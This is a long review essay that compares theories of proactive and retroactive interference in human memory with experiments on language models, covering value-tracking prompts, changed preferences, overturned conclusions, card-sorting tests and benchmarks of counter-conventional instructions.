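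Every adult once had childhood intuitions, so Shtulman and Valcarcel could not use a control group without them and had to compare different statements. They matched the statements closely, but some of the counterintuitive ones may have been harder for other reasons, or students may have learned those facts less well. Poor learning more plausibly explains wrong answers about genetics than slow but correct answers about the Earth and the Sun, because nearly every student has known the correct answers about the Earth and the Sun for years.

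Time alone does not seem to remove the conflict. In a follow-up, Shtulman tested 104 adults with an average age of about 20 and 48 with an average age of 65, and found evidence that the intuitions persist more than four decades after people learn the science. One likely reason is that the old beliefs remain useful. Someone choosing a shady place to sit for the afternoon can get the right answer by treating the Sun as moving, so people keep practicing the intuition in everyday life in a way they never do with an old word list.

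## Theories of interference and the predictions they make for models

Psychologists disagree about what happens to an old answer when someone learns a new one. The old answer may stay at full strength and compete with the new one, or it may weaken. People may also lose track of which answer came first, or link the old one to a situation that seems to have ended. Several theories combine these ideas, but each idea leads to different predictions about when the old answer will return.

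### Competition at recall

In 1932 John McGeoch proposed that a cue brings to mind all the answers a person has learned for it, and that the person tends to recall the stronger ones. On this account, learning house-LEASE leaves house-RENT intact in memory. The evidence includes experiments, reviewed by Kliegl and Bäuml, in which people recalled fewer second-list answers after extra practice on the first list and more of them after extra practice on the second.

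Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, turned this idea into mathematics. In their model, each studied pair leaves a trace that contains the cue, the answer and some of the surrounding context. At the test, a person draws traces at random, with these probabilities:

P(trace) = (its context match × its cue strength) ÷ (the sum of that product over all traces + a small constant)

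The constant stands for everything the person learned outside the experiment. People get only a few draws, four in the simulations, and may fail to reconstruct the answer from the trace they draw. Practising LEASE increases the denominator of the fraction for RENT, so RENT becomes harder to find even though its trace has not changed. This is enough to reproduce Barnes and Underwood's finding that people lose access to old answers even when they are allowed to give both answers.

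Competition theory seems to predict that intrusions and interference rise together, but Melton and Irwin found that intrusions eventually fell as interference grew. Mensink and Raaijmakers suggest that practice also makes it easier to recognise which list an answer came from. In one simulation, the chance of correctly rejecting a second-list answer rose from 46% after two practice trials to 87% after twenty. But they acknowledge that the rise and fall in intrusions depends on the settings they chose.

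A recent experiment is harder to reconcile with competition. In *Retrieval Competition in Proactive Interference*, Zhang, Tang and Liu (2025) had 62 students learn two lists of picture-word pairs, studying the first list either once or three times. Studying it three times instead of once raised recall of that list from 37% to 73% but did not increase interference. On an immediate test, reusing a picture from the first list lowered recall of its second-list word by 9 percentage points after three rounds of first-list study and by 11 after one.

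Language models use a similar ratio to turn scores into probabilities. They raise *e* to the power of each score and divide each result by the total. In a hypothetical example, the current answer leads each of *m* old answers by a log-odds margin of 4, which makes it about 55 times as likely as any one of them. Its probability is then e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + *m*), which falls as *m* grows.

| Number of old answers (*m*) | 3 | 54 | 399 |
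|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the current answer | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The current answer is the single most likely one in every column, but with 399 old answers competing, a model that samples from these probabilities will usually give an old one. Keeping the current answer's probability at 0.95 would then require a margin of about 8.9. Stronger old answers also lower this probability by shrinking the margin. With 54 old answers, cutting the margin from 4 to 3 lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.27.

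The formula does not include the order of learning, so 54 newer competitors would interfere as much as 54 older ones. Competition alone therefore cannot explain why proactive interference grows with delay while retroactive interference shrinks.

### Unlearning

Melton and Irwin thought competition was only part of the explanation, and proposed that people also unlearn the old answers while practising the new ones. As Wixted describes the theory, someone who has learned house-RENT thinks of RENT while practising house-LEASE, and because RENT is now wrong, its link to "house" weakens. In 1948 Underwood added that unlearned answers should recover spontaneously, which would explain why proactive interference grows with delay.

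Evidence against the theory appeared in the 1960s. According to Mensink and Raaijmakers, several researchers found proactive interference on tests that were meant to remove competition by allowing both answers. On the same kind of test, Koppenaal found no recovery of the old answers, and Postman and colleagues concluded that recovery happened only in certain circumstances. The encyclopedia entry *Interference and Forgetting* suggests that results might vary because the first list's answers may compete with still older ones that are also recovering, so people may not recall more of the first list's answers as time passes.

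Unlearning describes what happens in the simplest kind of neural network, though it may be a poor account of human memory. In a network with a single weight, let −1 represent the old answer, +1 the new one and 0 neither. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weight in proportion to the remaining error, for example by removing a tenth of that error at each step.

A network that starts at 0 has an error of 1, which falls to 0.9ⁿ after *n* steps. One that starts at −1 has an error of 2, which falls to 2 × 0.9ⁿ. The second network is always behind by the number of steps needed to halve the error:

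ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 6.6 steps

The first network, which starts at 0, needs 22 steps to reach a weight of 0.9, and the second, which starts at −1, needs 29. If the old answer were ten times as strong, the second network would start at −10 and would need about 23 extra steps instead of 6.6. After ten steps, the first network has reached 0.65 and the second only 0.30, so stopping training then can make a delay look like an inability to learn.

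With enough training, both networks end up with nearly the same weight. Simple gradient learning therefore predicts that earlier training delays learning the new rule but does not permanently block it, and it includes no mechanism for the old answer to return. A lasting block requires another cause, such as loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long earlier training.

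Larger networks may take longer than this example suggests. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) explains that error falls exponentially, as it does here, in networks that start with strong connections and mostly adjust their final layer. Networks that start with weak connections learn more slowly, and their progress tends to stall along the way.

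### Losing track of which answer is current

Underwood proposed in 1945 that people keep both answers but lose track of which came last. This would explain why proactive interference is often absent immediately after learning. Kliegl and Bäuml also cite a 1968 experiment in which leaving three days between the two lists reduced interference, though they note a conflicting study. In 1974 Tulving and Watkins reduced interference by testing people on the old list before teaching the new one, which may have made the two lists easier to tell apart.

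Mensink and Raaijmakers model the passage of time as a gradual change in context, which includes a person's surroundings and state of mind. Immediately after the second list, the context is still similar to the one in which the person learned that list, so it matches the second list's memory traces better than the first's. As the context changes, the second list loses most of this advantage, and the old answers can cause more interference without becoming any stronger.

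Remembering that an answer has changed seems to help people recall the new one. Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, found that people gave more old answers by mistake after a day than on an immediate test. People were more likely to recall the new answer if they also remembered the old one and that it had changed. But noticing a change during study involves recalling the old answer, which gives people practice at it. Cox and colleagues found that this practice increased interference unless people still remembered the change at the test.

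Zhang and colleagues found that interference fell from 10 percentage points on the immediate test to 4 a day later. This is weaker evidence against the account than it seems, because the same students took both tests on the same pairs, and the first test may have affected the second. The students were also allowed to give both answers, so they did not need to know which was newer.

### Inferring that a new situation has begun

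If a rat learns to fear a tone in one box and loses that fear in another, the fear can return when the rat goes back to the first box. Psychologists call this renewal. In *Context, time, and memory retrieval in the interference paradigms of Pavlovian learning* (1993), Mark Bouton argued that animals keep both memories, and that context and the passage of time affect which one they retrieve. Spontaneous recovery can then be seen as a kind of renewal in which time has changed the context.

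Fear can also return when the rat never leaves the original box, so a theory needs to explain what counts as a new context. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) proposes that animals sort their experiences by "latent causes", meaning hidden situations that explain what they observe. The animal starts by assuming that there are few such situations and that events close together in time belong to the same one.

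When the shocks stop, the rat can reduce its surprise by weakening the old link between tone and shock, or by inferring a new situation in which tones are harmless. If the surprise is small, the rat is more likely to change the old memory by a small amount, whereas if it is very large, the rat is more likely to start a new memory and leave the old one almost unchanged. Strong memories should therefore be especially hard to erase, because they make the missing shock more surprising.

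This theory also explains why old responses return with time. It weights each past event by one divided by the time since it happened. Suppose an animal has one lesson in the old situation on Monday and one in the new situation at the same hour on Tuesday. One hour after the second lesson, the old situation has a weight of 1/25 and the new one has a weight of 1, so the old situation's share of the total is about 4%. Thirty days after the second lesson, the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, and the old situation's share is 49%. The share approaches half but never exceeds it, so the theory predicts only partial recovery. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that a few experiments appear to show complete recovery.

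If a sudden change creates a new memory, a gradual change should be more likely to alter the old one. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this in rats that had learned to expect a shock after a tone. The next day, each rat heard 24 more tones. One group received no more shocks, a second received five shocks at lengthening intervals, and a third received five at mostly shortening intervals. No group received shocks with the last nine tones.

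A month later, the rats whose shocks had gradually become rarer froze for 22% of the tone, down from 30%. Freezing had risen from 24% to 28% in the rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly, and from 27% to 34% in the third group. The second and third groups had received the same number of shocks, so the timing seems to have mattered. The changes were small, but the pattern was clearer in a second experiment, in which other rats received the same training and then two shocks without a tone. The gradual group then froze for 32% of the tone, compared with 54% and 56% in the other groups.

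Experiments on mice challenge the latent-cause account. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that either of two tones could precede sugar water. They then played the first tone without sugar for five days. According to the latent-cause account, the mice should have inferred that they were in a new situation and kept the old memory. Then, for several days, the researchers gave sugar only after the second tone. When both tones again predicted sugar, the mice relearned the first more slowly than the second.

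Jeong and colleagues conclude that the later rewards erased the old memory. They argue that mice store which cue came before a reward, so the memory weakens when the reward arrives without that cue. Slow relearning is indirect evidence of erasure, but latent-cause models do not predict slow relearning here.

Standard neural networks have no built-in way to start a separate memory when the situation changes. In *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on four mathematical functions, one after another. A standard network forgot the earlier functions badly, while a network that also received a distinct signal for each inferred situation forgot only a little. People usually don't forget the way the standard network did. In a study that Flesch and colleagues review, people learned two tasks better in separate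 blocks than mixed together, while standard networks learned them better mixed.

We might therefore expect training to erase old answers more easily in a neural network than in a person. But a language model also gets information about its situation from the prompt, so fine-tuning on one style of prompt could teach it a new answer for that style alone and leave the old answer in place elsewhere.

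### Six predictions

These accounts suggest six predictions for language models. Testing any of them requires a control, such as a model that learned only the new answer, or a set of questions that have no old answer.

**1. Most errors are old answers.** All four accounts allow this, though a model that had completely unlearned an answer would no longer give it. In a model, such an error could be a value that the prompt has since replaced, a retired function name or a choice that follows the previous rule. The prediction fails if most errors are blanks, invented answers or answers to other questions, or if the control gives the old answer just as often.

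Interference can also occur without errors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Retrieval Competition*, gave students a choice between two words from the same list, so the old answer was never an option. An earlier pairing slowed their responses to second-list pairs but did not reduce their accuracy. Even when a model answers correctly, researchers can check how much probability it gives the old answer, or look for traces of that answer in its internal activity.

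**2. The effect grows with the number and strength of old associations.** This prediction follows most directly from competition. Within a prompt, number means how many values a label had before the current one, and strength could mean how often each appeared. For answers stored in the weights, strength could mean how often the old answer occurred in the training data, or the probability the model assigned to it before the update.

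Adding old values also makes a prompt longer, so a fair test needs control prompts of equal length filled with unrelated values. If accuracy falls equally in both, the prediction fails because length explains the drop. In fine-tuning, the prediction fails if models replace strong old answers as quickly as weak ones. The one-weight example predicts that stronger answers take longer to replace, though the delay grows less than proportionally with strength. The result may also depend on what the model has to change, since extra practice helped rats when the two smells swapped meanings but hindered them when smell stopped mattering.

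**3. The effect grows with cue similarity.** A cue that resembles an old one should bring the old answer to mind more strongly. *Interference and Forgetting* points out that what matters is how similarly the learner interprets the cues, not how similar the cues themselves are. For a language model, "capital of France" and "the city where the French government sits" share few words but may produce similar internal activity. Researchers could compare identical labels, paraphrases and unrelated labels, and measure how similarly the model represents them. If unrelated labels cause as much harm as identical ones, the prediction is wrong and the model has a general problem with the amount of material.

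**4. The old answer returns after a delay or a change of setting.** Context drift and latent causes both predict this, but the one-weight example does not. Time alone cannot change a model whose weights are fixed, so a delay has to be represented by something else. Within a conversation, it could be a long stretch of unrelated text between the correction and the question. After fine-tuning, it could be further training on unrelated material. A theorem about the "elasticity" of language models gives a separate reason to expect further training to bring old behaviour back. A change of setting could be another language, a different prompt format, or a move from answering questions to writing code.

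The prediction requires the old answer to become more common than in a control model that never learned it. A decline in the new answer is not enough, because the model may just be forgetting the new answer. The prediction fails if the old answer stays at the control's level across long delays and varied settings.

**5. Marking old material as separate helps.** If people confuse old and new answers because they lose track of their order, dates or clear boundaries should reduce the confusion. In a prompt, the mark could be a heading, a date or a note that the earlier values no longer apply. In training, developers could attach a year or version number to each example. A fair test would use marks that don't reveal the answer and compare them with neutral text of the same length. The prediction fails if the marks help no more than the neutral text, or if they help just as much when there is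 no old answer.

**6. Greater capacity helps.** This prediction comes mainly from Kane and Engle's finding that people with greater working-memory capacity had less interference, since none of the four accounts strictly requires it. In the competition example, a model with greater capacity might give the current answer a larger margin. Raising the margin from 4 to 6 would increase the answer's probability from 0.12 to 0.50 with 399 competitors. Flesch and colleagues also describe evidence that brains reduce interference by representing different tasks in separate patterns of activity, which may be easier in a larger network.

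The number of weights and the amount of reasoning a model does before answering are better candidate measures of this capacity than the number of words it can read at once, because a longer prompt can hold more old answers as well as the new one. Larger models have often trained on more text, which may strengthen their old answers. Size could therefore help with conflicts inside a prompt but not with conflicts between the prompt and the weights. A fair test would compare models that do equally well when there is no old answer. If the larger models lose as much accuracy as the smaller ones when an old answer is present, size does not protect against interference.

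## Experiments inside the prompt: replaced facts and changed rules

Researchers can look for interference in a language model most easily within a prompt, because they control all the text and its order. They can also repeat a test many times without earlier attempts affecting later ones.

### Tracking values that keep changing

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun asked models to track labels whose values kept changing. Their simplest example has three labels with four values each.

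| Label | Old values, in order | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Visual art | Braque, Pollock, Basquiat | seascape |
| Tools | hook remover, plunger, ruler | hammer |
| Landform | moraine, plain, valley | dune |

The updates for different labels came in shuffled order, so the model read Braque, then hook remover, then Pollock. After the last update, the model had to give the latest value of every label. The whole stream was still in the prompt, so the model had access to all of it.

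The full test had 46 labels with between 3 and 400 values each, or up to 18,400 pairs. Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. At 400 values, the largest models were still fairly accurate, while all but one in the next size group down had fallen to zero. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of values and then collapsed almost to zero.

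Long prompts can be hard for reasons unrelated to old values, so Wang and Sun fixed the stream at 46 labels with 125 or 350 values each and varied only how many labels they asked about. Accuracy still fell as that number rose. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when asked about two labels, but less than 5% when asked about all 46.

Length therefore cannot explain the fall, but old values do not fully explain it either. The model still found the latest value for each of those two labels, although each had more than a hundred old ones. The larger models also reported all 46 values perfectly when each label had only three, so failure seems to require both many old values and many questions. Wang and Sun conclude that the labels compete for a limited capacity to resist interference. But they did not test a prompt of the same length with 46 labels whose values never changed, so some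 of the difficulty may come from finding 46 scattered answers in a long text.

Another of their experiments has a similar weakness. They made the values longer by running words together, as in "BraqueBasquiatPopart", and every model scored below 40% once values were ten words long. Copying such a string exactly may be difficult even with no old values to interfere.

Wang and Sun contrast the steady decline in models with human performance, which levels off as updates accumulate. Their evidence about people comes from Oberauer and Vockenberg's much smaller updating task. People might do very badly on 46 labels with hundreds of values each.

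### A control without old values

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single variable to track and added unrelated lines to keep the prompt length constant. The model was nearly perfect when the variable never changed, but at the same length, its accuracy fell as the number of old values rose. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of that variable, and the other two were values from elsewhere in the prompt.

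Larger models could handle more changes. GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion weights still made mistakes with 64 old values, but they answered every question correctly when the prompt was equally long and the variable never changed. The prompt without changes is close to the control group in an A-B, A-C experiment, and the comparison is strong evidence that old values cause the errors. The results support the predictions that most errors are old answers and that the effect grows with the number of old values.

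Facts can also compete when none has replaced another. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts about which person was in which place. As more facts shared a person or a place, the models still recognised the true facts but increasingly accepted false combinations of the same people and places. People show a similar effect, which fits the competition account.

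### Newer models and longer histories

The single-variable task is easy for some newer models. With 256 old values and a short written explanation before each answer, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly.

Guo and colleagues then made the history harder to follow. In one task, models read a log of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 warehouse slots, and had to say what a particular slot now held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though Opus ran out of space on another nine. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state instead of the log.

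These failures are weaker evidence of interference. Each operation depends on earlier ones, so a single error can make the answer wrong even if no old value competes with the right one. A model that got each operation right 99.8% of the time would correctly answer a question requiring 500 operations only about 37% of the time. The final-state control removes both the old values and the calculation, so it cannot separate their effects.

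A smaller, better-controlled comparison included logs in which an operation took effect only when a later line confirmed it. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions about these logs correctly, and 16 of 17 when the log had the same operations but stated each effect where it happened. Delayed confirmation seems to make the history harder to follow, but 17 questions are too few to estimate how much harder.

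### Asking for the first value or the latest

Wang and Sun always asked for the latest value. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models sequences with 46 labels and up to 300 values per label, and asked for either the first or the latest value of each label. Asking for the latest value tests proactive interference, and asking for the first tests retroactive interference.

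With three values per label, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for first values and 3% for latest values. The researchers gave each model two endurance scores, adapted from Wang and Sun, one for first values and one for latest values. Each score is the area under the model's accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale, and a perfect model would score about 188. Every model scored higher on first values. The average gap was 69.5 points, a very large effect (d = 1.73, the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps).

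When models got the latest value wrong, they gave another value of the same label in 56.1% of cases, compared with 46.0% when they got the first value wrong. Intrusions were therefore common in both directions. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave no value.

The gap between scores on first values and latest values varied greatly across models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 ranked first on first values, with 186.4, but 35th on latest values, with 22.0. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that reasoning helps models retain early information but does not help them find the newest.

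The o1 result may have another cause. Both o1 and the reasoning model o4-mini scored 22.0, which is what a model would get if it answered perfectly with three values per label and got nothing right with ten or more. Such a sudden drop would be strange in a model that can find the first of 300 values, so the models may have failed to finish their answers. Wang and Sun saw reasoning models run out of output space on a similar task. However, Chattaraj and Raj excluded runs in which a model answered for fewer than half the labels, which should have removed many unfinished answers.

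At least one published figure also looks wrong. GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1, even though GPT-5's accuracy with 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. With that accuracy, GPT-5's score could not have exceeded about 182. The overall gap across 39 models is too large to depend on one such error, but the scores of individual models need checking.

### Where the two studies disagree

| | Wang and Sun | Chattaraj and Raj |
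|---|---|---|
| Models in the size analysis | 30 open models | 39 open and proprietary models |
| Measure of size | Four size classes | Number of weights, often estimated |
| Variation in latest-value scores explained | 26% (R² = 0.26) | 6% (R² = 0.06) |
| Values that never appeared in the prompt | Increasingly common under heavy load | 0.2% of latest-value errors |
| Typical old value given under light load | One just before the latest | One from early in the sequence |

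Wang and Sun's 26% combines the effects of a model's size class and the amount of text it can read at once, but only size class made a significant difference. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores and almost none in latest-value scores. They conclude that remembering early values depends on capacity, while choosing the newest value depends on how attention works.

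Their size estimates are too rough to support such a firm conclusion. Companies rarely publish the size of their proprietary models, and the study lists GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, as having the same 2,500 billion weights as the full model. Errors like this can hide a real relationship. Meta published the sizes of its Llama 3 models, and their latest-value scores rise from 1.0 at 1 billion weights to 87.1 at 70 billion, but fall to 57.2 at 405 billion. Greater size seems to help up to a point, which only partly supports the prediction that capacity protects against interference.

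The disagreement about how often models invent values is harder to settle. Wang and Sun report that models increasingly give values that never appeared as the load becomes very heavy. Chattaraj and Raj found almost none, but their figure combines errors from light and heavy loads and leaves out runs with many missing answers. Wang and Sun also tested very small models, down to 0.6 billion weights. Guo and colleagues found no invented values among Qwen's 333 errors, though that task involved only one variable. Models that can still do the task seem to confuse old values with new ones far more often than they invent one.

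Guo and colleagues also agree with Wang and Sun that the old values models return by mistake tend to be recent ones. In their simple tracking task, the most recent old value appeared more often than chance, and all seven of GPT-4o's errors were one of the two most recent old values. People's intrusions on short-term memory tests show a similar pattern. But the studies arranged their prompts differently, so early values may still be the main source of errors in some layouts.

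### Whether models reverse the human pattern

Chattaraj and Raj describe their result as the opposite of the usual result in people. In people, however, retroactive interference is larger than proactive interference mainly when the test comes soon after learning.

The models had to answer immediately after reading the sequence, so they should be compared with people who were also tested immediately. The models do show the opposite pattern from those people. Neither Chattaraj and Raj nor Wang and Sun report adding unrelated text between the last update and the question, so we can't tell from their results whether the balance would shift with delay, as it does in people.

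Part of the gap may come from where the answers were. The sequences in Chattaraj and Raj's study seem to have opened with one value for each of the 46 labels, so a model could find every first value in the first 46 pairs. The latest values were more scattered. In a long random sequence, they would be spread over about the last 200 pairs, on average. The latest values are therefore harder to find even if the old ones do not interfere. A fairer test would end with a block of 46 final values to match the block at the start.

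People and models also learned differently, since participants in the classic experiments practised each list several times and the models read each pair only once. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has an advantage in language models because text can influence only what comes after it, so early text influences more of the prompt. They did not examine the models' attention and acknowledge that this explanation is untested.

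### Changed preferences in conversation

Conversations contain distractions that a list of labels lacks, although a user rarely changes one preference 300 times. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICF-Bench, a test built from 2,000 dialogues in which models must ignore some earlier information while still using the rest. Models struggled with this, though they did well when all the earlier information still applied. Those that remembered more in that easier condition did not ignore outdated information any better. The effect of longer conversations varied by scenario.

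Such a test can show much less interference when the model chooses an answer from a list than when it writes its own. When Guo and colleagues reran part of ICF-Bench on Qwen2.5-7B, the model's accuracy was almost the same in both formats. But 82.1% of its wrong written answers were old preferences, compared with 29.4% of its wrong choices from a list.

Guo and colleagues also wrote 1,200 dialogues about preferences for meals, music and ways of learning. In one, a user prefers visual material, later switches to reading, and near the end says that "visual" was an earlier choice that no longer applies. Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual".

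When the user mentioned an old preference again just before the question, Qwen answered with that preference 75.5 to 94.5% of the time. Some of these mentions could have meant that the user had changed back. When the researchers made clear that the mention referred to the past, the figure fell to 25.5%. In a cleaner comparison with identical messages, moving a mention that clearly referred to the past closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position.

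A user who corrects a chatbot by writing "not visual any more, as I said before" repeats the old answer just before the model replies. The repetition may make weaker models more likely to use that answer.

### Conclusions that no longer hold

New evidence sometimes overturns a conclusion without replacing any particular fact. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this with invented words, so that models could not rely on what they already knew. A conversation might state that kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a kitylu, then add that Atool is an exception. After each new statement, the model had to say whether the conclusion followed and, in many conversations, whether the statement had strengthened or weakened it.

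The researchers tested nine models on 900 conversations. They compared how the models handled statements that supported their previous "yes" with how they handled statements that should have overturned it. On problems with general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 almost always handled supporting statements correctly but changed its answer in only 3.5% of the cases where it should have. It did better on problems about categories and subcategories, where the accuracy gap between the two kinds of statement was 25 percentage points instead of 94.

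Some models seemed to detect the change but still answer incorrectly. GPT-5-mini correctly described 95.4% of the overturning statements as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right yes-or-no answer on only 20.3% of them. Under the test's formal rules, the conclusion no longer held after these statements. In everyday language, the two answers can be consistent, because evidence can weaken a conclusion that is still probably true.

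Sadhu and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias. It resembles perseveration, but their main comparison cannot distinguish either from a tendency to say "yes". A model that always said "yes" would get every supporting statement right and every overturning statement wrong, even if its earlier answers had no influence on it. A better control would give a model all the statements at once, before it had answered anything. The study also had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would do better.

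Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting statements than on overturning ones. Written reasoning reduced the gap to about one point. Most of the retested models got worse at both questions when the researchers reversed the order, asking about a statement's effect before asking whether the conclusion followed. Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 97% of the overturning statements in the original order but only 26% in the new one. Its success in the original order therefore does not show that it understood the statement's effect independently of the first question.

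### Card sorting by language models

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the sorting rule changes without warning. Language models have done very badly on it in some studies and as well as people in others.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, had six open models sort 102 cards described in text. The models were right 27 to 44% of the time, compared with 70 to 80% for people in earlier research. Random choices among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Between 31 and 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule.

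The models had apparently not learned the rules, so they could not have been persisting with them, although the result looks like severe perseveration. They did not improve the longer a rule stayed in force, and their accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer. The researchers also made the models answer immediately, without written reasoning, because people take the test under time pressure.

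Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, directly tested the effect of reasoning. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64 cards and changed the rule after every ten correct answers in a row. With cards described in text, Claude averaged 0.5 completed runs of ten when it had to answer immediately and 5.0 when it could reason step by step, slightly more than the average of 4.73 among 30 people. The other two models improved almost as much.

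Claude's errors from applying the previous rule fell from 15.9 to 6.3, compared with 6.87 for people. Most of the remaining errors were probably the unavoidable first mistakes after a rule change. The models probably didn't succeed by recalling memorised descriptions of the famous test, because they did about as well on a disguised version in which they sorted alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons.

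*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared ten newer models with 11 people. To complete a rule, a participant had to get five answers in a row right. The score for each rule was five divided by the number of attempts, and the final score was the average over all the rules.

| Cards described in text | Three possible rules | Four possible rules |
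|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.848 | 0.815 |
| People who could not see earlier answers | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| People who could see earlier answers | 0.859 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.230 | 0.233 |

Models always have their earlier answers in context, so the fairer comparison is with the people who could see theirs. GPT-5 scored slightly below those people but within the normal range. It needed about six attempts per rule, of which five had to be correct, and it never returned to a rule that feedback had already excluded. With three possible rules, Qwen3-VL returned to an excluded rule on 73% of the occasions when it could have, so perseveration remains a serious problem for some models.

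The first rule in the test is a partial control, because no earlier rule competes with it. With three possible rules, GPT-5 took six attempts to complete the first one, about the same as its average across all the rules, so it shows no sign of proactive interference on this task.

Several models that did well on text failed when they were given pictures of the cards. With three possible rules, o4-mini's score fell from 0.789 to 0.347, while people's scores hardly changed. Some errors on the picture version that look like inflexibility may therefore start with misreading a card.

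### Why a changed rule can be easier than a changed value

A new rule in card sorting competes with two or three others, while a new value in Wang and Sun's task could compete with 399 old ones. The model also had to find the right value for each of 46 labels. The competition formula predicts that this difference will matter.

Feedback also helps. When a rule changes, the next answer that follows the old rule gets the response "incorrect", which shows the model that the rule has changed and leaves few others to try. In a stream of values, only a later value with the same label shows that an earlier one is outdated. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention cannot switch off an outdated entry, so old values remain available whenever the model looks for the current one. Wang and Sun tried telling models to forget earlier values, with little success.

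A model can also state a rule in a few words before applying it. In card sorting, it can write that the rule is probably colour, check this against its last few results and then choose a card. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that seeing the earlier answers does not make the test trivial, because the current rule never appears among them and the model still has to infer it. After that, however, the model has only one rule to keep track of. In Wang and Sun's largest task, a model that reasoned through the problem might have to check thousands of pairs. In three of their four comparisons, models that reasoned did no better than versions that did not.

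The models may also have had an easier problem than some of the people in earlier experiments. The instructions for the 2026 card test listed every feature that could determine the match, so the correct rule was always among the listed options. Levine's participants had no such list and kept looking for the wrong kind of rule. A model that sorts cards well might still make that mistake.

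## Entrenched behaviour against new instructions: benchmarks and deployed systems

In the prompt experiments, models read both the old answer and its replacement in the same text. In many everyday failures, the old response is instead a default the model learned in training, and it persists when a user asks for something else. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for plain paragraphs and get bullet points.

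Researchers can change the instruction, but they cannot remove the training to see how the same model would behave without the habit, so they have no control like the group that learns only A-C. Before attributing a failure to old training, they have to rule out other explanations. The model may have misread the instruction, the instruction may have been unclear, or the usual response may have been a reasonable guess.

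### Instructions that break with convention

People who write example answers for fine-tuning tend to follow the same conventions, such as spelling words correctly, putting advice in lists and adding comments to code. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reverses such conventions in 1,012 instructions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese.

| Type | Example | Lowest and highest English scores (out of 100) |
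|---|---|---|
| Flawed question | A multiple-choice problem in which every option is wrong | 6 and 66 |
| Deliberate flaws in text | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third | 14 and 88 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command and add no comments | 62 and 86 |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or paragraph breaks | 16 and 73 |
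| Deliberately wrong answers | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right | 0 and 94 |
| Misleading resemblance | Two friends run the length of a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far did each run? | 38 and 71 |
| Instructions changed midway | Ask about gemstones, cancel that, then ask how many sides a triangle has | 40 and 85 |
| Text that contradicts the facts | Name the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* according to a passage that credits H.G. Wells | 46 and 85 |

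OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score in English (75.7). Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a small open model that answers without reasoning first, had the lowest (30.4). Models that reasoned before answering generally did better. Some models that follow ordinary instructions well did badly. For example, Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval, which tests ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on this benchmark.

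We would expect that drop if training habits were interfering, but the two tests contain different tasks, and the unusual ones may be harder. When Claude 4 Opus had to put three typos in a sentence, it put in four, so it miscounted but had no difficulty breaking the habit of correct spelling. In the gemstone example, the prompt contains both the old request and the new one, so a failure there may have little to do with training.

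Some of the instructions were also ambiguous. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to describe 23 high-protein foods and "strictly avoid using bullet point format". It wrote a numbered list, which the researchers marked as a failure. The list probably does reflect a formatting habit, but it used numbers rather than bullet points. Doubao 1.6, a ByteDance model, failed to follow a clearer instruction. It had to answer only one of five easy questions correctly, but it answered all five correctly.

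Models can often produce the unusual response if they have enough attempts. When the researchers collected 32 answers to each instruction and counted only the best, four of the five models they tried scored close to 90 or above. The models were therefore usually able to give the right response, which fits the idea that a stronger default was overriding it. The right response could still have been much less likely than the default, because a model that succeeds on only 10% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32.

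### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

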